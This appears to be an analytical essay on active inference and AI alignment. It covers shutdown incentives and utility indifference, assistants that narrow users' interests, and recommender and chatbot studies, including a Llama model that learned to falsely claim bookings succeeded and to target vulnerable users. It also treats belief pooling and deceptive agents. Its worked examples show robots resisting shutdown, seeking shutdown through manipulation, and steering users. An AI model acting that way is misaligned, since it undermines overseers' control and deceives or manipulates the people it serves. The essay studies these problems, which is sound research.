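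This argument works best for knowledge, because G rewards learning directly. It is weaker for survival, where it depends on the designer choosing a very long horizon. A robot that plans one stack ahead loses only 1.54 nats by being switched off, and one that prefers to be off in the evening loses nothing. Leventov later distinguished active inference as a way of building agents from active inference as a theory of what every agent should strive for, and equated only the theory with instrumental convergence.

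He also worries about what an agent might come to believe about itself. He suggests that people have a built-in expectation that they are agents who minimise free energy, which acts as a preference about what kind of agent to be. An AI with the same expectation might sometimes rank it above the preferences its designers gave it. Even if the designers left this expectation out, a sufficiently intelligent AI could acquire it by reading about active inference.

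Leventov himself is unsure whether this expectation has much content. An active inference agent minimises free energy whatever its preferences are, so believing this about itself gives it no reason to favour one outcome over another. The belief also wouldn't enter C unless the agent could revise C. The risk is greater for an agent that learns its own preferences and repeats the white paper's inference from "things that persist minimise free energy" to "I ought to persist".

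### A preference for running

Suppose a designer follows the white paper's advice and adds two outcomes, "running" and "off", to the robot's model. C assigns 0.99 to running and 0.01 to off. A plan certain to end in shutdown then has a G of ln(1/0.01), or 4.61 nats, and one that keeps the robot running has a G of ln(1/0.99), or 0.01 nats.

If this preference is independent of the one about the owner's reaction, the two scores add. Running with an upset owner scores 4.62, while being off with a pleased owner scores 4.83. The robot prefers the lower score, so it would rather upset its owner than be switched off by a pleased one. The scores also add up over time, so 100 steps off total 461 nats, compared with 1 for staying on.

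The drive is limited because the risk term favours an exact match with C. A robot with these preferences therefore has no reason to reduce its chance of being off below 1%. Kiefer suggests that objectives with a target are more stable than those that can always be increased, and that a "paperclip stabilizer" may be less threatening than a paperclip maximiser.

The designer could instead make the preference depend on a command from the owner. C is as before until the owner gives the command, and then it assigns 0.99 to off and 0.01 to running.

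| Preference | Has the owner given the command? | G for running | G for off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Yes or no | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Conditional | No | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Conditional | Yes | 4.61 | 0.01 |

A robot with the conditional preference obeys the command. Its score is 0.01 whether or not the command comes, so it gains nothing by preventing or provoking the command.

The robot's task upsets this balance. If the owner gives the command before the robot has cleared a desk of rubbish, the owner ends up neutral instead of pleased. That outcome is 1.44 nats worse for the robot, so it now has a reason to prevent the command.

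The information term also stops the robot from being indifferent to the command, even if C is neutral about it. When the robot doesn't know whether the owner will give the command, the term rewards it for finding out. The reward is 0.69 nats if the owner is equally likely to give the command or not, but only 0.06 if the chance is 1%. This gives the robot a reason to leave the switch working, but also a reason to behave badly enough that the owner can't decide whether to use it.

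### Utility indifference

One way to restore the balance is to compensate the agent for being switched off. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines people guarding against a disloyal AI by keeping a finger on a detonator. A clever AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person holding it. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the detonation, so that it would gain nothing by interfering.

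Soares and colleagues analyse a version of this in three steps. The agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. U_N is the agent's normal goal, U_S rewards it for shutting down, and a is its first action. The agent maximises

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

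If the agent is shut down, the correction f(a) adds the value it would have expected to achieve if left running and subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. This makes the expected value the same whether or not the button is pressed. A fixed correction wouldn't achieve this, because the agent would resist the button if the correction were too low and try to get someone to press it if it were too high. The right amount also changes with the agent's prospects, so a correction that made the agent indifferent this morning would be too low if it won the lottery this afternoon.

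Soares and colleagues prove that the corrected agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't give up any of its normal goal to make a press more or less likely. But it also won't give up any of that goal to preserve its shutdown behaviour. If it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines respond to the shutdown button takes any extra effort, it leaves that feature out. The desk-clearing robot's conditional preference has a similar gap, because it covers only the robot's own status. If the robot had set a second machine to work next door, nothing in C would require that machine to stop.

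The corrected agent also acts as if the button will never be pressed. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss has an expected value of 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent values this plan at 10 and builds the arm.

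The desk-clearing robot could go wrong in the same way without building anything. Suppose its owner switches it off whenever, and only when, it upsets them. With the correction in place and the information term off, the robot judges each plan by what happens if the owner doesn't press the switch. If it discards a stack and the owner doesn't switch it off, the papers must have been rubbish and the owner must be pleased. Discarding therefore scores 0.22, compared with 1.66 for leaving the stack, even if the robot is 99% sure the owner wants the papers. The robot allows the owner to switch it off but ignores the harm that makes them do it.

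Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem, but they consider the machinery problem harder because the agent receives compensation for anything it destroys that would matter only after a shutdown. They also point out that nobody has defined a safe shutdown for an agent halfway through a construction project. They concluded in 2015 that the shutdown problem remained open.

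*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an agent the goal of being shut down. An agent with access to its off button would press it. If the agent worked out how to escape human control, it would shut down instead of harming anyone, and the shutdown would warn people of its dangerous capabilities. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an agent would manipulate people into switching it off, which *Shutdown-seeking AI* considers a less serious problem.

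The desk-clearing robot shows what the objection involves. If its preferences put probability 0.99 on being off and 0.01 on running, being switched off by an upset owner scores 4.62 and staying on with a pleased owner scores 4.83. The robot prefers the lower score, so if it can't reach the switch itself and its owner uses the switch only when upset, it will throw away wanted papers to get switched off.

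### Lifelike agents

Kiefer, a co-author of the white paper, thinks that an AI would have to be alive, in a broad sense, to have values. Living things tend towards disorder and variety, within limits set by their structure, and he argues that their motivation comes from this physical process. In a brain, random fluctuations are part of the thinking. A digital computer suppresses them so that its program runs exactly, and the same program could run on any other machine. Kiefer therefore denies that a simulated agent truly wants anything, even if it minimises free energy. He thinks such an agent's apparent alignment is unreliable because it may not hold in new situations.

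Kiefer doesn't see self-preservation as the essence of agency. He compares rigid devotion to preserving one's present form with cancer, and says that selfishness is something life has learned. He expects that living agents can revise their own goals, including drives that seem innate, and thinks this ability could be a basis for moral behaviour. He adds that machines of this kind could no longer copy their knowledge easily, which would limit their growth in power.

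But the account offers little help in getting an agent to accept shutdown. The desk-clearing robot gives shutdown a score of 4.61, and will act on that score, whether or not it truly cares. Kiefer also accepts that living creatures usually avoid death. An agent that doesn't mind changing its form may still refuse to let someone else decide when it changes. He concedes that plankton are deeply aligned with people by his standard, so agreement on particular values has to come from elsewhere, such as a shared culture. He urges great caution about creating complex artificial life.

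Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, expects the opposite from lifelike agents. He defines general intelligence as the ability to exploit an environment on one's own behalf, and argues that it requires a hierarchy of drives rooted in self-preservation. He doesn't discuss active inference by name, but such an agent would fit the design reading. A useful robot waiter or care assistant would need autonomy, creativity and its own motivation, which would also let it deceive and disobey.

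Minai thinks people can achieve at most "bounded alignment", where an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. People expect roughly the same of well-behaved humans and trained animals. He suggests teaching agents values in stages as their abilities grow, the way children learn them, and making agents enough like animals that they and people can understand each other. He calls kill switches "both counterproductive and futile" for agents that operate independently and keep learning.

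Minai bases the case for a basic drive to survive on animals, which all descend from ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce. A robot can be useful without that history. It needs to avoid falling down the stairs, but its designer can list "damaged" and "switched off" as separate outcomes in C and make the robot averse only to damage. The robot would still have a reason to stay on so that it could do its work, and the only way to remove that reason entirely would be to remove its preference for getting the work done.

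## Whether such agents would make people more predictable

An agent can do its job more easily if the people around it are predictable. In their white paper, Friston and colleagues write that, as a rule of thumb, maximising model evidence means "making the world as predictable as possible". They are describing cooperation, where two agents that share a model can anticipate each other. But an AI assistant's world includes people, so the assistant could also make that world more predictable by narrowing what people do. Friston and colleagues don't want this, and they count the loss of "a healthy diversity of perspectives" among the ways alignment could go wrong. Whether an agent that follows the mathematics would narrow people's behaviour anyway depends on what it prefers and how much it still has to learn.

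### When steering lowers expected free energy

Suppose a user asks an assistant about football, cooking, history and music equally often. The assistant could use its suggestions to steer 97% of the user's choices to football, leaving 1% for each of the other topics. If the choices teach the assistant nothing new, its expected free energy (G) reduces to the negative expected log preference.

If the assistant has flat preferences, C gives each topic a probability of 0.25 and every action scores ln 4, or 1.39 nats, so steering gains nothing. Steering cuts ambiguity from 1.39 to 0.17 because the person's choices become less random, but it raises risk from 0 to 1.22 because those choices no longer match C.

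Now suppose the assistant learned its preferences by counting past choices, as the agents of Sajid and colleagues do. Last year the user chose football 70% of the time and each of the other three 10%, so C is 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The user's interests have broadened since then, so leaving the user alone has a G of 0.25 × ln(1/0.7) + 0.75 × ln(1/0.1), or 1.82. Steering the user back towards football lowers G to 0.42.

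The assistant would steer the user even if the user's habits hadn't changed. A user who still chose football 70% of the time would match C exactly, but G would be 0.94 because of the remaining ambiguity. The assistant therefore prefers a user whose choices are more regular than the habits it copied.

Information-seeking counteracts this. If each choice instead reveals exactly what is on the user's mind that day, ambiguity is zero and G equals risk.

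| Assistant's preferences | User's choices if left alone | What the choices reveal | G for leaving alone | G for steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Even | Nothing | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Flat | Even | Everything | 0 | 1.22 |
| Copied from last year | Even | Nothing | 1.82 | 0.42 |
| Copied from last year | Even | Everything | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Copied from last year | 70% football | Nothing | 0.94 | 0.42 |
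| Copied from last year | 70% football | Everything | 0 | 0.25 |

A curious assistant with flat preferences would choose to leave the user alone. With copied preferences, curiosity protects users whose habits haven't changed since last year, but not those whose interests have broadened. This protection also lasts only while the assistant has something to learn, so it can continue for moods, which change daily, but ends for a settled taste once the assistant knows it.

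*Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* relies on this curiosity when it denies that minimising surprise forces people into "a narrow homeostasis". The same paper predicts that when a person and a computer both behave as active inference agents, they will settle into a "mutually predictable region" of behaviour, where neither has to model unusual cases accurately. It also describes agents that put effort into simplifying their surroundings to make the future easier to control, as people do when they sort documents on a computer desktop. Much of this makes an interface pleasant to use, but it becomes a problem when the computer also simplifies the person's behaviour. The paper is purely theoretical, so it can't show whether curiosity or the tendency towards predictability would be stronger.

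An assistant with flat preferences over topics can still have an incentive to steer the user. Suppose its only preference is over the user's reaction, with 0.9 on "satisfied" and 0.1 on "dissatisfied", and it satisfies the user 95% of the time on football but 80% of the time on anything else. If it learns nothing from the reactions, steering the user toward football lowers G from 0.46 to 0.23, so the assistant gains from narrowing the user's interests to the topic it handles best.

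An assistant that keeps learning its preferences also counts the results of its own steering. If its tallies start at 70, 10, 10 and 10, they reach 167, 11, 11 and 11 after 100 steered choices, and the advantage of steering grows from 1.40 to 1.96 nats. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) warns that repeated choices are not necessarily evidence of a fixed preference, because a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies.

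### Making a person's world simpler

An assistant could also narrow someone's life for their supposed good, if it measures well-being by model evidence as Da Costa and colleagues do. Suppose someone's days come in four kinds, and their model gives each kind a probability of 25%. Every day then counts as 1.39 nats of harm. If the assistant makes 97% of days the same kind, the harm stays the same at first, because the person still expects all four kinds equally. As they learn the new pattern, it falls to an average of 0.17 nats. This result doesn't depend on whether the usual day is a good one. The benefit comes only after the person has adapted, so an assistant that plans further ahead has more reason to narrow their life in this way.

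A defender could reply that people expect some variety, so a monotonous life would surprise them. That is probably true of most people at first, but the expectation of variety can weaken over time, like any other. Measuring well-being against the person's preferences alone would be safer, as long as those preferences don't adapt to circumstances too.

People might even help such an agent make them more predictable. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, has conjectured that if minds work by active inference, people will tend to act in ways that prove their models right, even when this harms them. Someone who expects to be disliked at parties might stand silently in a corner and so confirm the expectation. An assistant that maximised this person's model evidence would help them avoid company. But the tendency could have another cause, since people gain socially from appearing to have been right.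 Finding it in solitary animals would therefore be better evidence for Kulveit's explanation than finding it in people.

### Recommenders and chatbots that change their users

The experimental evidence comes from other kinds of machine learning. Stuart Russell has warned that a recommender system, which chooses what a website shows each visitor, can get more clicks either by learning what people like or by changing people until their clicks are easier to predict.

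A system can come to do this without planning ahead. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed this with a small prediction task. A program had to guess two random numbers that each averaged zero, so its best immediate guess was zero for both. But a guess above 0.5 for the second number made the first one perfectly predictable in the next round. Programs that learned only from their immediate errors did not learn to make such guesses. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the surviving programs often guessed too high on the second number, because doing so had made their later guesses easier.

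Krueger and colleagues applied the same selection to a simulated news recommender. Seeing an article on a topic always increased a user's interest in that topic, and users became more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them. Selection made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Because the researchers had built the influence on users into the simulation, they showed only that selection strengthened it. The same could happen with active inference assistants. An assistant with flat preferences and a short planning horizon has no incentive to steer anyone, but a company that kept whichever versions predicted their users best might end up with versions that steer them.

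*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell et al., 2022) simulated users whose tastes could change. Users with some tastes chose less randomly than others, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. A recommender that planned for long-term engagement moved users' tastes into the same narrow range, and a short-sighted one did so to a lesser degree. The paper scored each recommender's content by the tastes users had at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

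| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender scores highest on current engagement, but its content scores slightly below zero when judged by users' original tastes. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting that rewarded manipulation, and they point out that real settings may not do so.

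Language models can learn similar tactics from user feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the chatbot's booking tool failed, and users gave the chatbot poor ratings if it admitted this. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The second tactic changes users' preferences to match what the system can deliver.

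In a task resembling therapy, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in users who rewarded it for doing so. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, it learned to recognise them and behaved normally with the rest, so a test on average users could easily miss the problem. Williams and colleagues also used other language models to filter bad conversations out of the training data. This helped in some tasks but sometimes produced subtler manipulation.

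People's behaviour can narrow even when no system gains from it. In the simulations in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), repeated training led every recommender except a random one to make users' choices more alike than their preferences justified. According to the paper, this can happen even if the underlying preferences stay the same.

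For beliefs, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe a loop in which an AI system learns opinions from its users and repeats them back, and the users take them for independent evidence. In their mathematical model, a group of N members, one of them the AI, settles on a false belief whenever

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

Here λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's stated belief, relative to its own, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. Qiu and colleagues also examined real conversations with ChatGPT's underlying models and found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of users' messages after new GPT versions came out. In some cases diversity increased over time, perhaps because people were discovering more uses for the models. The drops fit the proposed loop, but a new release can also change who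 uses a chatbot and what for.

### Limiting the influence

A designer could freeze the assistant's preferences so that it stops learning from its own steering. This doesn't help the user whose interests have broadened, because the frozen preferences still favour football. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly argues that systems aligned to a society's historical preferences become steadily less aligned as people and circumstances change.

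Krueger and colleagues tried to stop programs from benefiting from their own influence by rotating them through separate copies of the environment. If a program made its environment more predictable, the next program to use that copy got the benefit. This largely worked in the small tests but not in the news recommender. It would also work poorly for a personal assistant, which is useful partly because it stays with one person.

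Carroll and colleagues instead trained the recommender on all three scores, which in effect penalised it for changing users' tastes. It lost some current engagement but did much better on the other two scores. Because a company can't observe tastes directly, the researchers also trained a recommender on a model of users learned from past clicks. Its combined score was 15.5, close to the 16.1 achieved by training on the simulated users directly. Real people may be harder to model than simulated ones, and the method requires an assumption about how choices reflect tastes. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* adds that recommenders that perform well on historical data often deteriorate quickly with real users.

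*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences away from those they would have developed under a baseline. When nobody can observe the preferences, it suggests comparing the choices people make in a fixed situation. For the assistant, that could mean offering the user all four topics without recommending any of them. It recommends measures including the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most about 0.69 nats.

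By this measure, moving the user from even choices to 97% football is a change of 0.32. A penalty of 4.4 times the divergence would cancel the 1.40 nats that the assistant with copied preferences gains from steering this far. But the assistant could still gain by steering less, since moving the user to two-thirds football gains 0.81 nats and incurs a penalty of only 0.40. The divergence grows slowly at first while the gain grows in proportion to the change, so a penalty of this form always leaves some steering worthwhile. A strict limit stops the assistant at a known point but lets it steer freely up to that point.

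The choice of baseline matters just as much. If the designer uses last year's habits as the baseline, steering the user to 97% football counts as a change of 0.08, while leaving their choices evenly split counts as 0.11. Under a limit of 0.10, the recommender could steer the user but could not leave them alone. Carroll and colleagues call original preferences a "very crude" baseline, since people's tastes also change without a recommender's influence.

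Krueger and colleagues distinguish an AI that has no incentive to change people's preferences from one that has an incentive to preserve them. They often favour the first, because people should be able to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. An assistant penalised for any change in its user's interests has a reason not to recommend a book that might give them a new interest. An assistant with flat preferences over topics has no such reason, though its designer would still have to make sure that it isn't much better at pleasing people on some topics than on others.

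## Sharing beliefs among agents

Friston and colleagues want agents to become predictable to one another by sharing their beliefs, in the form of probability distributions over states that they all model. A desk-clearing robot that has examined a stack of papers could report a 67% probability that the stack is rubbish, and a second robot could use that figure without looking at the stack.

In their white paper, Friston and colleagues illustrate the idea with an elephant. Someone locked in a large dark room feels a tail, then several legs and finally a trunk, and concludes that there is an elephant in the room. If five friends are spread around the same room and everyone reports what they feel, the group reaches that conclusion quickly. The six people make much the same inference, but in parallel.

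Unlike a single brain with twelve hands, though, six people benefit from each other's reports only if they can interpret them. They need shared concepts of a trunk, a leg and a tail, and shared words for them. Each person also has to separate what they are touching, which matters to everyone, from where they are standing.

Artificial agents need the same common ground. The order of the desk-clearing robot's two states is arbitrary. If a second robot has them in the opposite order, it will interpret the message "67% in state one" as a 67% chance of wanted papers when the sender meant rubbish.

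### Turning a belief into an observation

The white paper describes a group of agents as one large factor graph. Each node is a factor, one of the smaller distributions that multiply together to form a generative model. Connected factors update each other by passing messages. If we cut the graph into pieces, each piece can be an agent. Messages within a piece are the agent's own inference, and messages between pieces are communication. Agents on either side of a cut need their own copies of the factors they communicate about.

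Friston, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Federated inference and belief sharing*, turn this into a procedure:

1. Each agent observes the world and updates its belief about a shared factor, such as the location of a predator.
2. It broadcasts the parameters of that belief, which here are a list of probabilities. The message therefore conveys the agent's confidence as well as its best guess.
3. The other agents receive the list through an extra observation channel, alongside sight. Their likelihood array A for this channel is an identity matrix, so they take each signal to mean exactly the state it names.
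4. Each agent adds the logarithms of the probabilities it has received to its own and rescales the result.

For agent n, the update is

ln Qₙ(s) = ln Pₙ(s) + ln Pₙ(o | s) + Σ ln Qₘ(s) + constant

The first term is the agent's belief before its latest observation, the second is the evidence from that observation, and the sum covers the beliefs of all the other agents. Those beliefs already include their senders' priors, so a receiver takes on the priors as well as the evidence. Friston and colleagues compare the resulting consensus to a "hive mind". An uncertain agent sends a nearly flat distribution, which has little effect on the receiver's belief, while a confident agent's belief dominates the sum.

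Messages have to arrive as observations because a Markov blanket separates each agent from the others. If one agent could write directly into another's beliefs, the two would no longer be distinct agents. The white paper adds that every message must identify its origin and the factor it concerns. It proposes sending these messages over the Spatial Web, a planned network standard.

### Learning a common language

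Friston and colleagues tested the procedure on three simulated sentinels sitting back to back. Each could see about a third of the horizon and could tell a friend from a foe only at close range. In one run, a visitor circled them for eight time steps. When they could communicate, the third sentinel worked out the visitor's location from the first one's reports before seeing anything itself. Without communication, it became sure only at the fifth step, when the visitor came into view. The reports didn't always help. The first sentinel had slightly higher free energy at the third step, as if the other two had distracted it.

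In these runs, the sentinels knew from the start what each signal meant. Further simulations removed part of that knowledge.

| Learner | What it had to learn | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A child who sees and hears what its parent does | What the signals mean | Almost complete after 32 episodes |
| Three agents with no common language | A set of signals to share | Nearly identical signals after about 128 episodes |
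| A novice who can hear experienced sentinels | How to interpret what it sees | As good as the others after about 64 episodes |
| A novice who cannot hear them | How to interpret what it sees | Still poor after 512 episodes |

The agents that invented a language developed different signals from the original sentinels, so the two groups would not have understood each other. The invented language also had one signal for two neighbouring locations.

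In every simulation, the researchers supplied the list of hidden states (nine locations, two distances, and friend or foe), so no agent had to discover which states were worth distinguishing. The agents that invented signals could already interpret what they saw, and the novice that learned to see already understood the signals. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that belief sharing requires a common frame of reference and a channel that doesn't distort the messages.

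### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose two desk-clearing robots start at even odds that a stack of papers is rubbish. One notices a coffee stain and the other an old date. Each clue is twice as common on rubbish as on wanted papers, and the clues are independent, so the correct pooled odds are 2 × 2, or 4 to 1, that the stack is rubbish.

The robots reach this answer the first time they exchange posteriors, which are their beliefs after accounting for the evidence. If they repeat the exchange and treat each message as new evidence, they multiply 4 by 4, and then 16 by 16.

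| | Odds that the stack is rubbish | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before any exchange | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| After the first | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| After the second | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| After the third | 256 to 1 | 99.6% |

Neither robot has looked at the papers again, but after the third exchange both are above 98.3% confidence, the level at which the robot in the earlier example stopped asking its owner. They would discard the stack without asking, even though one in five such stacks is wanted.

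Friston and colleagues' sentinels don't hear their own broadcasts, so they can't directly count their own beliefs as evidence. The same rule would not help the two robots here, because each robot's evidence comes back to it in the other's message.

In *Belief sharing*, Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024) showed that agents can reinforce each other's prior beliefs by sharing them. Their agents searched a network of locations for an object, using a sensor that was right 80% of the time. In one simulation, two agents began with a slight belief that the object was at location 11 or 13. They grew more confident even though the researchers prevented them from gathering more evidence, an effect Çatal and colleagues call an echo chamber.

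In another simulation, four agents began with a strong belief that the object was at location 1. All of them eventually went there and observed that it was missing, but they could not rule the location out. Suppose, for example, that each agent starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of location 1. An agent that goes there and sees nothing should divide its odds by 4, which leaves 2.25 to 1. Three messages from the others, each at 9 to 1, then raise the odds to about 1,640 to 1. Çatal and colleagues call this self-doubt, because the other agents' messages far outweigh the agent's own observation.

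### Sending evidence instead of conclusions

To fix this, Çatal and colleagues had each agent send only the likelihood, meaning what its latest observation implies about the shared state. The two robots would each send 2 to 1 once, reach 4 to 1, and stay there until one of them saw something new. When the researchers reran their simulations this way, both failures disappeared.

However, across all combinations of starting positions and object locations, agents that shared likelihoods found the object about as often as agents that shared posteriors, and both found it more often than agents that did not communicate. The advantage of sharing likelihoods is that an agent's confidence better matches its evidence, which matters for safety if the agent uses its confidence to decide when to ask a person.

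The method also treats every agent as an independent observer. If both robots had reacted to the same coffee stain, the correct odds would be 2 to 1, but sharing likelihoods would still give 4 to 1.

Agents can instead keep sending posteriors and remove whatever they already had in common. Wu, Imani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference*, give the rule for n robots that hold the same belief after each exchange:

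new shared belief ∝ (product of the n robots' beliefs) / (old shared belief)ⁿ⁻¹

After the first exchange, our two robots share a belief of 4 to 1. If they see nothing new, multiplying their beliefs gives 16 to 1, and dividing by the old shared belief gives 4 to 1 again. Wu and colleagues prefer that each robot send only the evidence it has gathered since the last exchange. This gives the same answer and still works if messages arrive late or get lost, whereas dividing by an outdated shared belief can produce negative counts.

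Double-counting is harder to correct when evidence can travel by several routes. Suppose robot A finds a clue worth 2 to 1 and tells robots B and C. Each adds an independent clue, also worth 2 to 1, and sends the combined 4 to 1 to robot D. D multiplies the two messages and gets 16 to 1, although there are only three clues, worth 8 to 1 in total. D could divide out the extra copy of A's clue only if it knew what A had sent. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015) gives a similar example in which removing a single link from the network makes exact correction impossible.

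Engineers call this problem "data incest" or "rumor propagation". According to *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019), solving it exactly in such a network requires tracking the pedigree of every new piece of information. A label naming only the latest sender, such as "from B", would not be enough for D.

Wu and colleagues found a related error in planning. Two robots with the same beliefs will both go to inspect the same stack, because each judges it the most informative. If the stack is equally likely to be in either of two states and one look reveals which, each robot expects to gain 0.69 nats of information. Together they expect 1.39 nats, but the team can learn only 0.69. Correcting how the robots combine their beliefs afterwards doesn't help, because the duplication is in their plans.

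In their solution, robots commit to plans one at a time and broadcast the evidence they expect to collect, so later robots can look elsewhere. When each robot can calculate exactly what its plan would add, the team gets at least half of the largest possible information gain. In simulated exploration tasks, this achieved most of the benefit of planning centrally for the whole team, and the work required grew only in proportion to the number of robots.

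### Choosing whom to listen to

An agent in a large group cannot attend to every message. The white paper suggests that each agent select the messages with the greatest expected information gain. But the agent calculates that gain using its own model, so if it believes that like-minded sources are more reliable, it will expect to learn more from them.

In *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference*, Albarracin, Demekas and colleagues (2022) built this bias into 15 agents on a simulated social network. At each step, an agent posted one of two hashtags and read a post by one neighbour. The agent used what it read to infer which of two rival ideas was true and what its neighbours believed. The agents could not see one another's beliefs, and by default they treated a hashtag as a 73% reliable sign of what its author thought. The researchers ran each combination of settings 100 times, for 100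 steps each time.

When few agents were connected, the group often split into opposing camps, however strong the bias was. Agreement was more likely when more agents were connected, but with a strong bias, most runs could still end in a split even when each pair of agents had an 80% chance of being connected. Splits also became more common when agents formed habits of reading the same neighbours.

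Albarracin and colleagues expected fewer splits among agents that thought their neighbours' opinions changed quickly, because those agents would keep checking on everyone. When bias was weaker, they instead found more splits among these agents. Neither of the ideas the agents formed opinions about was true in the simulation, so the results show when agents agree but not whether they agree on the right answer.

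Agents can also exchange beliefs honestly and still explain the world differently. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated 16 agents choosing between two theories of combustion. Under the phlogiston theory, a burning solid releases a substance and loses mass, while under the oxygen theory it takes up oxygen and gains mass, as solids did in the simulation. Eight agents observed only the change in mass, and the other eight observed only the uptake of gas, which both theories predicted equally well.

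When the agents shared what each theory predicted but not how strongly they favoured it, those watching the mass settled on oxygen and those watching the gas settled on phlogiston. Once they also shared their support for each theory, both groups favoured oxygen. A designer therefore has to decide which beliefs agents exchange and how they combine them.

Hallgren and colleagues' agents average the logarithms of their beliefs instead of adding them, so repeating a message doesn't inflate anyone's confidence. But averaging gives independent evidence too little weight. If two robots have independent clues that each favor the same hypothesis 2 to 1, averaging leaves the odds at 2 to 1, when they should be 4 to 1.

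### When a sender lies

Çatal and colleagues assumed "full and honest collaboration" and left dishonesty to future work. Under Friston and colleagues' identity mapping, agents take every message at face value. Those assumptions may not hold for deployed AI agents, especially when their goals conflict. *Trilemma* (2026) examined language-model agents working together over Slack, a messaging service. Another language model read their records and found 213 occasions, in 60 of 82 runs, when an agent came to believe that another was not being truthful. It could not tell whether those suspicions were correct.

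Under the basic rule, one liar can outweigh many honest agents. Suppose ten robots examine the same stack. Nine of them each find an independent clue that favors the papers being wanted by 2 to 1, so their combined odds are 512 to 1. An attacker has taken over the tenth, which reports odds of 1,000 to 1 that the papers are rubbish. Multiplying the odds from all ten gives about 2 to 1 for rubbish. A robot that cannot ask its owner would then throw the papers away, since its threshold is 51%. If the tenth robot claimed to be certain, no finite amount of evidence could outweigh it.

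Sending likelihoods doesn't solve this, because an agent can lie about its evidence as easily as about its conclusions. *Defending Non-Bayesian Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (2016) makes the same criticism of several established rules for pooling beliefs, which incorporate malicious messages in the same way as honest ones.

One defence is to discard the most extreme messages. If an honest robot dropped the highest and lowest of the nine it received, it would be left with its own clue and seven honest reports, which together give odds of 256 to 1 that the papers are wanted. But it would also discard the report of an honest colleague that had watched the owner throw the papers out.

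*A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning* (Mitra, Richards and Sundaram, 2019) replaces averaging with a rule based on the minimum of the agents' beliefs, and proves that a variant withstands agents that deliberately spread misinformation. *A New Approach for Distributed Hypothesis Testing with Extensions to Byzantine-Resilience* (2019) explains that such guarantees depend on how the network is connected and what each agent can observe. For example, if only one robot can see into a room, the others cannot check its reports.

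An agent can also allow for lies in its model. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), a receiver thinks that the sender is truthful with some probability and otherwise sends whatever serves its own purposes. Suppose a truthful robot reports "rubbish" for 99% of rubbish stacks and 1% of wanted ones, so that its report is worth 99 to 1. If the receiver thinks there is a 10% chance that the sender is compromised and always reports "rubbish", the calculation becomes

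(0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1) ≈ 9

The report is now worth only 9 to 1. A 10% chance of deception keeps any single report below 10 to 1, however accurate a truthful sender is. An active inference agent could represent this by replacing the identity mapping with a hidden state for whether the sender is honest. *Social Reality Construction via Active Inference* (2026) uses a different safeguard, in which two agents attending to the same object each accept the other's representation of it only with a certain probability.

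An agent that trusts whoever agrees with it recreates the bias that split Albarracin and colleagues' networks. Trusting whoever has been accurate leaves it open to a liar who reports honestly for months and then deceives it once. If the agent has come to put the chance of deception at 0.1%, a single message from that sender can shift its odds on a claim by a factor of almost 1,000.

Provenance also helps here, although it doesn't reveal which sender is lying. If the robots stored each piece of evidence with its source, they can remove everything the compromised robot sent and recalculate, which returns them to 512 to 1. If they kept only their merged beliefs, they can't tell how much of their confidence came from the lie.

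## Whether shared beliefs produce shared goals

Agents that pool their evidence honestly can end up with the same beliefs about the world. In *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile* (2023), Roman Leventov argues that once people and AI systems have the same generative model, goal alignment "will take care of itself". He divides a model into facts about the present state of the world, science about how the world changes, and methodology, which covers how to reason, including about ethics. He considers methodology the most important part because agents that reason alike can work out the science together and then agree on the facts. People and AIs that start from the same facts and principles should then arrive at the same predictions and plans.

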